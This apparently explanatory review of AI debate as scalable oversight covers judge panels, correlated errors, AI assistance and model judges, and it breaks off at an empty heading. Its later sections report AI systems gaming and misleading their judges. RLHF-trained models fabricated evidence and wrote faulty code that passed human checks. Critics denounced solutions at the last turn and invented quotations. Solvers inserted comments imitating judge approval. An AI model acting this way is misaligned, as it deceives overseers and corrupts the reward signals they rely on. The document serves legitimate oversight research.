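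The best rule for independent judges gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. In this example the weights are 0.41 for each of the three weakest judges, 0.85 for the next and 2.2 for the best, who outvotes the other four combined. The organiser does not need to know the accuracies exactly. Here, someone who is right only 60% of the time could estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the two of them would agree, and the resulting weights would give 89.8% accuracy. This works because the judges' errors are independent. If most of the judges shared an error, the method would give them extra weight for it.

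### When judges make the same mistake

Judges of one debate all read the same transcript, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) works out how this changes the jury theorem. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, so a thousand jurors would be misled just as five would.

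In their model, each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority almost certainly agrees with that observer. But the ideal observer is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so adding jurors moves the majority's accuracy toward, but never above, the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose that on a fifth of debates the transcript misleads every judge, and that each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. Each must then be right on 87.5% of the other debates, because 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%. On those debates, a majority of five is right 98.4% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 98.4% = 78.7% overall.

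| Judges | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, all wrong together on a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |

In the right-hand column, three judges provide two-thirds of the possible gain, and no number of judges can exceed 80%. Panels of AI models have the same weakness, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

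An organiser can look for shared errors by giving each planted case to two judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about nine cases out of 100. In the shared-error example, both will be wrong in about 21. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is right. When two independent judges agree, they are right 84% of the time, compared with only 74% in the shared-error example.

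Dietrich and List's argument suggests that giving the judges different evidence could raise the limit. The organiser could hold several separate debates on the same question and show each judge a different one. An honest debater that overlooks the engineer's letter in one debate about the dam may find it in another. The debates would still have much in common if the same model wrote them all, so this would help less than independent evidence.

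### One slow verdict or several quick ones

An organiser with 50 minutes of judging time for each question can get five ten-minute verdicts or one 50-minute verdict. If the quick judges are each right 70% of the time, the slow judge must be right about 84% of the time to match their majority vote when their errors are independent, but only 79% in the shared-error example.

A single slow judge has more time for checking than five quick judges who share the same 50 minutes. A first reading of a 900-word transcript takes four and a half minutes, so five judges spend more than 22 of their 50 minutes on first readings, and each has five and a half minutes left for checking. A single judge has more than 45. That may be enough to consult the source and discover that the transcript was misleading. Quick readers who had only the transcript would not discover this, however many there were.

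Quick verdicts from several judges work better when mistakes come mainly from lapses of attention, because different judges will probably miss different things. But the organiser can divide the time too finely. If 30 minutes are split among three judges who are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time. Five judges with six minutes each do better only if each is still right more than 66% of the time. If hurrying reduces their individual accuracy to 65%, their majority verdict is right only 76.5% of the time.

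The organiser can also save time by asking a third judge only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but takes an average of only 2.4 verdicts if each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent.

Nobody has established the best balance for AI debates. AISI's research agenda cites work suggesting that people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. That would leave most of the time for cases in between, where more thought can change the answer.

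### Panels that read AI debates

Carro and colleagues provide the main evidence on human panels. They took individual verdicts from three of their experiments and sorted 216 judges into 72 artificial groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate but had not been recruited to vote together. They then worked out how each group would have voted before and after reading the debate.

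| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Individual verdicts of people who then held a discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Both voting methods gained 19.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This gain compares panels before and after a debate, so it does not show how much more accurate a panel is than a single judge. Across the three experiments, about 59% of individual judges answered correctly after reading. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63% by majority, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore probably added about four points, and the debate accounts for most of the rest. Voting also lowered the panels' accuracy before the debate, because when individual judges are usually wrong, their majority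 is wrong even more often.

Weighting the votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, with 47 of 72 groups right compared with 45 for a simple majority, but that difference is too small to justify choosing one method over the other. AISI's agenda also raises the possibility of giving less weight to badly calibrated judges, which would stop a judge who always reports 95% from dominating the vote.

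The make-up of the group mattered much more than the voting method. After the debate, the majority was right in 83% of groups where most members had the correct general belief, but in only 42% of groups where most had the false one. A panel of people who share a misconception is therefore a poor safeguard, and a debater trained to exploit that misconception could win over most of them at once.

### Why discussion helped in another experiment

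In Carro and colleagues' discussion experiment, 127 people first judged a debate alone and then discussed it in an online chat, in groups of two to four judges with a neutral coordinator. The chats lasted three to ten minutes. Seven people changed from the right answer to the wrong one, and six changed the other way. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 even though accuracy did not improve, so an organiser could not treat the rise in confidence as evidence that the discussion had helped.

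*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) found a large benefit from discussion. The researchers asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to some of the questions. Among the 280 groups with complete records, the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Having a second chance to answer does not fully explain this, since error fell by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed.

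The results may differ partly because these people estimated numbers, while Carro and colleagues' judges chose between two statements. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) show that exchanging opinions can improve a group's estimates while making its votes worse. They imagine a committee deciding whether to build some software or buy it for $100,000, when building would cost less. Before the discussion, members' average estimate of the building cost is $132,500 and 60% vote against building. Afterwards, the average improves to $120,000, but 80% vote against building because two more members' estimates are now above $100,000.

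When people share only their votes, those in the majority see little reason to change, so most of the changes come from the minority and the majority grows, whether or not it is right. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people's judgements independent if the group has to decide by voting.

The two experiments also measured different things. Navajas and colleagues got their result by averaging the answers of several groups that had talked separately. The answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of their members' first answers. Carro and colleagues scored individuals after a single discussion, so they did not test averaging across separate groups, which worked best in Buenos Aires.

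Carro and colleagues' judges may also have had less to tell one another, because they knew little about the topic and had all just read the same 600 words. People estimating the height of a tower can each contribute a different fact or comparison, and participants in a follow-up experiment said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments.

These explanations are untested, because nobody has varied the type of answer, the number of groups and the shared evidence within one experiment on AI debates. Until somebody does, an organiser should record every judge's verdict and confidence before any discussion. A useful trial would then have several small groups discuss the same debate separately, ask each group for a probability instead of a vote, and compare the average of those probabilities with the verdicts the judges gave alone.

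## Giving the judge AI help, or letting a model judge

An AI system can help a judge who cannot keep up with the arguments, for example by finding evidence, pointing out flaws or recommending a verdict. A model can also give the verdict instead of a person. Help improves oversight only if the judge notices when the assistant is wrong, and experiments show that people often don't. Model judges read faster and don't get tired, but it is hard to tell whether their verdicts come from evaluating the arguments well or from answers already learned in training.

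### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person and an AI system together can do better than either alone, even if the person never checks what the system says. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model about difficult multiple-choice questions did better than both unaided people and the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people were most accurate when they asked the model nothing, and those who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer turns in the conversation on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6).

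Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where nobody could know the answer beforehand. It is only a correlation, and harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But deference to the model could explain much of the original success.

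Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them. If the person answers those and defers to the model on the rest, the pair is right on 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. That is better than the model alone, but the person still accepts every error the model makes on the other questions. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on the questions that people can answer. Once they make none, the strategy is the same as accepting every answer, and a developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward all its false answers.

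### Two experiments on deference

The 2025 preprint of the same paper, *Confirmation bias*, describes an experiment with questions that few people could answer. Each of 192 online participants received four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

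Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better to accept its direct answers. Those who read the two arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the researchers asked the model directly before the experiment, it answered 192 of the questions wrongly, and participants got 72 of these right (38%). In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer when it talked to the participant. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or worked out the answer from several of them. Participants therefore caught about one error in five by questioning the model, and most of these checks would have failed if its replies had been consistent.

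In an unplanned analysis, reading both arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong. But it also made them trust the model less, even though the model was usually right, and made their stated probabilities less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better).

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

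People with the research questions were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been at least as accurate as people's research, which took about 1,700 hours if everybody used the full time.

Research also increased people's average confidence in GPT-4's answers, even in the wrong ones. Many participants reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. That is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed a contradiction anyway. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to 79%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 50%. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to 71%. Participants' confidence rose instead, so they probably made too much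 of finding nothing, unless they had trusted the model too little at the start.

GPT-4's research questions may have failed because they came from the same model that had made the mistakes. Experts examined the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An organiser should therefore compare any form of oversight with simply accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues also recommend comparing oversight with open consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the answer it prefers instead of an assigned one. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than open consultancy with a leading model as the adviser.

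### Critiques and rating assistants

Critiques give the judge a specific flaw to check. William Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques of summaries in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues tested them on model-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes invented problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that McAleese's critic also outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

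Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what an AI assistant should show human raters. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and could search the web. An AI rater was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right on 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers looked for ways to help people judge those sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's work, and a tenth had no help.

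| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-turn debate | No clear change | No clear change |

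The table shows two kinds of mistake. Under-reliance means rejecting help that was right, and over-reliance means doing worse than unaided because the help was wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict under-relied least, going wrong only 14% of the time when the AI was right, but they over-relied most, even though the interface had warned them that the AI could be mistaken. Raters who saw only the evidence under-relied more, at 21%, but did not measurably over-rely, and evidence alone was the only form of help that improved accuracy overall. Raters who saw the two opposing cases may have ignored them.

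A test in which the AI was mostly right could have made the wrong display look better. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right, which was 60% of the time on these sentences. A loss of about 22 points on the other 40% would cancel that gain. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise overall accuracy by about 13 points, even though raters would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

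In a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7%, evidence no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters. An organiser who introduces an assistant should keep some judges working without it, to notice when it stops helping.

#### Sending people only the uncertain cases

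Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and a majority of people decide the other 280. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the evidence.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from a similar division of work. The questions covered subjects including specialist knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and combining it with people raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between the two would have reached at most 77.8%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to where people would do better.

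Xu and colleagues then took the questions where the model was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. As in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions.

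Another group received each question in smaller parts and answered those where the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. The researchers think the parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. An assistant that divides a question into parts can therefore leave out what the judge needs to check.

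### Model judges compared with people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people and model judges read debates about the same kind of COVID-19 claims. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o personas based on the human participants, with details such as age, education, politics and beliefs about the virus. GPT-4o with a persona was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

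The personas made the model more accurate but did not make it closely imitate the people. Persona judges agreed with human verdicts on 66.1% of debates, compared with the roughly 61% expected by chance from two unrelated judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1%. An organiser could not use such a persona to predict a particular person's verdict.

Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge their science debates. Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but its effect on models was mixed.

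| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, were statistically significant.

#### When the judge already knows the answer

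Many of these facts were probably in the models' training data. Their final accuracy therefore overstates their skill at judging arguments, because a judge that already knows the answer can ignore the debate. It also makes debate look less useful to them, because a judge that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most seven percentage points, whereas the human judges started below chance.

The same problem affects the COVID-19 result. The 78.5% is a final score, so it mixes what GPT-4o learned from the debate with what it already knew. Prior knowledge could explain much of GPT-4o's lead over people, but it cannot easily explain why GPT-4o did better with a persona than without one, since the underlying model was the same. Limited room for improvement also cannot explain why Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points, because that model gave up correct answers after reading the debate.

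Carro and colleagues tried to remove the models' advantage by instructing some of them to hold a false general belief. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. However, the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument.

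A fairer comparison would use documents that were written after the models were trained and that are unfamiliar to the human judges. Researchers would record every judge's accuracy before the debate and compare only those who started near chance. This would be closer to real oversight, where a judge who already knew the answer wouldn't need the debate.

### Panels of models

Adding more model judges did little to improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigning true beliefs to some copies and false beliefs to the others. After a debate, the majority vote was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

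Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even in panels where two of the three held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. In panels that discussed the case without having to agree, the judge in the minority was more likely to give in than to persuade the others. Among three copies, a minority judge with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while one with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time.

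Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment does not show which kind of variety mattered. Anyone using a panel should still avoid filling it with copies of one model.

### When debate helps a weaker model

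In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison with model judges. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about questions from nine sets, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges who could not see the source text usually did better with a debate than by answering directly, but those who had the text did best by reading it.

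On questions with no hidden text, the benefit of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 improved a little with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better answering alone, probably because it could not use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse judging debates between copies of itself than answering directly. Debate may therefore need a judge that is weaker than the debaters but can still follow their arguments.

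Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which side to argue. When it chose the wrong side, judges were much more accurate if an opponent replied than if they heard the model alone. When it chose the right side, having an opponent made judges somewhat less accurate. The first effect matters more in training, because the model is rewarded for each false answer the judge accepts.

#### One critique from a better checker

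Elasky and colleagues studied what makes an opponent useful. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic.

The measure of success was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves every solution has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

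| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
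| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's arguments to summarise. This explanation is uncertain because there were only five pairings, and the three where debate helped were also the most capable. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

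*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of a useful critique. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected requests only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program accepted the request even though the minimum is 5, so the judge changed its verdict and rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge had tested only the supplied examples and one trivial case.

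In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly stated in it that the program had a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection. A list of checks in a verdict therefore doesn't prove that the judge ran them.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If people respond the same way, an organiser could show them a solution and one critique, and skip the rebuttals to save time. This needs testing with people first, because rebuttals may matter more when a critic invents flaws, whereas the critics in this experiment mostly erred by approving bad solutions.

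### Errors that each option removes, passes on or adds

| Option | What it makes easier | What still depends on people | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found by an AI | Searching | Weighing the evidence | The AI omits a decisive source |
| An AI's verdict and reasons | Searching and reasoning | Noticing that the AI is wrong | Over-reliance |
| A critique | Finding the flaw | Checking the objection | Invented or missed flaws |
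| A model judge | Reading, remembering and staying alert | The verdicts used to train it | Favouring one position or its own kind of writing |

Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured the answer in a particular position, more so in debates than in other formats. They also suspected that Gemini judges undervalued arguments from GPT-3.5 because they preferred the writing of their own model family. The organiser can randomise the order of the answers, as with human judges, and might reduce any bias towards a judge's own family by using a judge from a different family than the debaters.

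A model that learns to predict human verdicts can remove people's random errors but strengthen their systematic ones. If 70% of people get a case right and the rest err through inattention, a model that always gives the most likely human verdict will get such cases right every time. But if 59% of people choose the longer argument whenever two are equally good, the same model will always choose the longer one. None of these experiments tested how far this happens by training a judge on human verdicts. But Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model judges favour longer answers, as people sometimes do.

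Agreement with people is a poor test of a model judge, because a model that has copied people's mistakes will agree with them most. The organiser needs to test the model on cases with known answers, including some that people usually get wrong.

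## Testing the judge against debaters trained to win

A test with known answers measures how often a judge is right on the cases the organiser picked. A debater trained to win over that judge tends to learn the arguments the judge gets wrong, so it can often mislead even a judge who scored well on the test.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of narrow claims, such as whether a log shows a certain figure. A debater defending the wrong date for the dam needs a false claim somewhere in its case, and can choose where to put it. If there are 20 possible places and the judge's errors are independent, the judge would get all 20 right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the other 64% of debates, the judge would accept a false claim in at least one of those places. The honest debater may narrow the dispute to that claim, as recursion is meant to allow, and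 still lose.

The 64% figure applies to a debater that knows every mistake the judge would make. A debater that placed its false claim at random would win only 5% of the time. A trained debater's win rate falls between the two, because training reveals which kinds of claim the judge tends to get wrong. Suppose one claim in ten depends on the difference between power and energy, and the judge is right on 68% of those claims and 98% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 95%. A debater that has learned only to put its false claim among the power and energy claims, whenever it can, wins about 28% of debates.

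If the judge's errors are clustered, so that it gets either all 20 claims in a debate right or all 20 wrong, the debater wins 5% of the time whatever it does. But a cluster that recurs across debates is the easiest pattern of errors for training to find. If errors are independent, the judge would have to be right on 99.5% of claims to hold a debater with full knowledge to one win in ten.

### Judge hacking and the case for juries

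Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make this argument about recursive debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win, and the crucial measure is the judge's worst-case performance across all the claims an adversary could reach. The mathematical guarantees for debate don't cover errors by the judge. Even Li and colleagues' protocol, whose guarantee holds for every question, assumes that the human judges the final subclaim correctly.

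Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries as a remedy, preferably juries of people who make different mistakes. A debater then has to find a claim that most of the jury gets wrong. With three judges who are each right 95% of the time and err independently, the 64% in the example falls to 14%. If three of the five percentage points of error come from mistakes that every judge makes, no jury of any size can bring it below 46%.

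They leave open how to weight confidence, how varied a jury should be, whether its members should talk, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues offer first answers. In their mixed juries, one person held a discussion with two models, each assigned to one of the statements. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, but the difference could be due to chance.

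Mixing different models seemed to matter in Carro and colleagues' panels. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges with the false belief switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those with the true belief gave it up 11.1% of the time. Panels made up of copies of one model showed the reverse pattern. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't test a jury in the worst case, because the debaters argued fixed statements and weren't trained against these judges.

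UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for a remedy in the debate's design. It separates the judging procedure, a tree of questions in which humans answer those at the ends of the branches, from the debate, which is a way to reach the procedure's result without running all of it. Even a perfect debate would reproduce any error in the procedure. The designer therefore has to make the procedure itself tolerate human mistakes, for example by changing when to consult people and how to train them. UK AISI expects this to solve only part of the problem.

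### When the opponent can expose the tactic

One obvious reply is that the opposing debater can correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose the dam's full capacity is 600 megawatts, and the 1962 debater cites a log from that year showing 600 megawatt-hours generated in a day. A judge who confuses power with energy takes this as proof. The 1964 debater answers that 600 megawatt-hours over 24 hours is an average of 25 megawatts. The judge, who would have got this wrong alone, can now settle it with one division.

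An opponent's warning about a trick works because it is easier to check than the original claim. The judge has to read the warning, so the opponent needs a turn after the trick. The judge must also be able to tell true warnings from false ones, because a dishonest debater can issue warnings too. A judge who trusts whoever sounds most like an engineer gains little from hearing that the other debater is only imitating one, since both debaters can make that accusation.

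Some of a judge's weaknesses could make any warning from the opposing debater ineffective. If an argument leaves the judge unable or unwilling to consider the other side fairly, even the best reply comes too late.

Even a useful opponent leaves some of the judge's mistakes uncorrected, and a trained debater will look for those. If replies corrected 70% of the mistakes, the judge's accuracy on narrow claims would rise from 95% to 98.5%, and the chance of at least one exploitable claim in 20 would fall from 64% to 26%. That is a large improvement, but 26% is still far higher than the average error rate of 1.5% per claim.

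### What training on human approval does without an opponent

The clearest evidence of a trained system misleading people comes from training on ordinary human feedback rather than from debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training models to give answers that people approve of. People then had three to ten minutes per case to judge whether the model's answers were correct.

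After the training, the model was better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. They approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 on programming problems. Without being told to deceive, the model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

This is close to consultancy, since the judge heard only one side. The finding shows that judge hacking happens with human judges and that short time limits do not prevent it. It does not show whether an opponent would have caught the invented evidence.

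### How persuasive AI systems are to people

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had people take a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either a person paid for success or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude persuaded people more often than the paid humans did, both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them.

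Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

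This is a warning for debate, because training a debater to win also trains it to persuade. But these persuaders worked alone, and the value of debate to a judge depends on whether an opponent can make false claims count against the debater who makes them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate made people more accurate overall and a lone adviser did not, but the debaters had not been trained against those judges.

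### Choosing or training debaters to persuade

Two experiments suggest that more persuasive debaters help the judge. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the debaters had not been trained to win. Instead, a model picked their most convincing drafts, so the arguments could exploit people only where their judgments of what is convincing match the model's. Software also checked the quotations. The result shows that moderate pressure to persuade can help human judges, but it is little guide to the effect of heavy pressure to exploit those judges' own weaknesses.

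*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained its debaters to win, with a model as judge. As the debaters got better at winning, their debates became slightly more useful for finding the right answer. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge helped less. The paper gives three reasons: the judge does not learn how strong the other answer is, cannot compare the two cases side by side, and is easier to exploit when nobody objects.

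Both experiments assigned each debater a side and measured whether the judge picked the correct one. The original proposal was meant to improve the debaters' own answers, and testing whether it does requires longer training and a different measure.

### Better answers from a judge under attack

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was valid. They trained both roles on the judge's verdicts alone. For comparison, they also trained a proposer with no critic on the same judge's approval, and another directly on the right answers as an upper bound.

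With the weak judge, proposals improved more under debate than with a lone proposer, though less than when the right answers were used. The judge's verdicts got worse during training. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic had the last word, they deteriorated sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first turn and denounced it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge fell for the same tactics, but more slowly.

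Answers could improve while the judge failed because a judge can be useless for one-off decisions and still push training in the right direction, as long as correct answers keep some advantage. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, its verdicts are right only 27.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. But a correct solution is four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right.

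Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules. The critic was rewarded only for rejections, not for honesty, and it spoke last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They ran each version once and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the lone proposer, so the evidence that debate does better is tentative. The transcripts provide much stronger evidence of the critic's behaviour.

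### Training that kept the judge reliable

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), had better results. The researchers trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. RLAIF works like RLHF, but an AI system gives the feedback. Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing the task better, which amounts to judge hacking when a judge gives the reward.

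Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge's approval, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic trained alongside, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), and a model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the stability more important, because on a task with no known answers, nobody can see where accuracy peaks and stop training there.

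The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won nearly every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left it too little room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training leads to judge hacking by default.

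The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to under 50 words. The critic then bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver rebut the critic brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn improved accuracy without making the debate more honest.

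In a side experiment that bears on whether exposure works, the researchers used the right answers to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a model trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. Convincing a judge that a solution contained an error was a separate skill from recognising the error, and a harder one.

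#### Why the two training experiments differ

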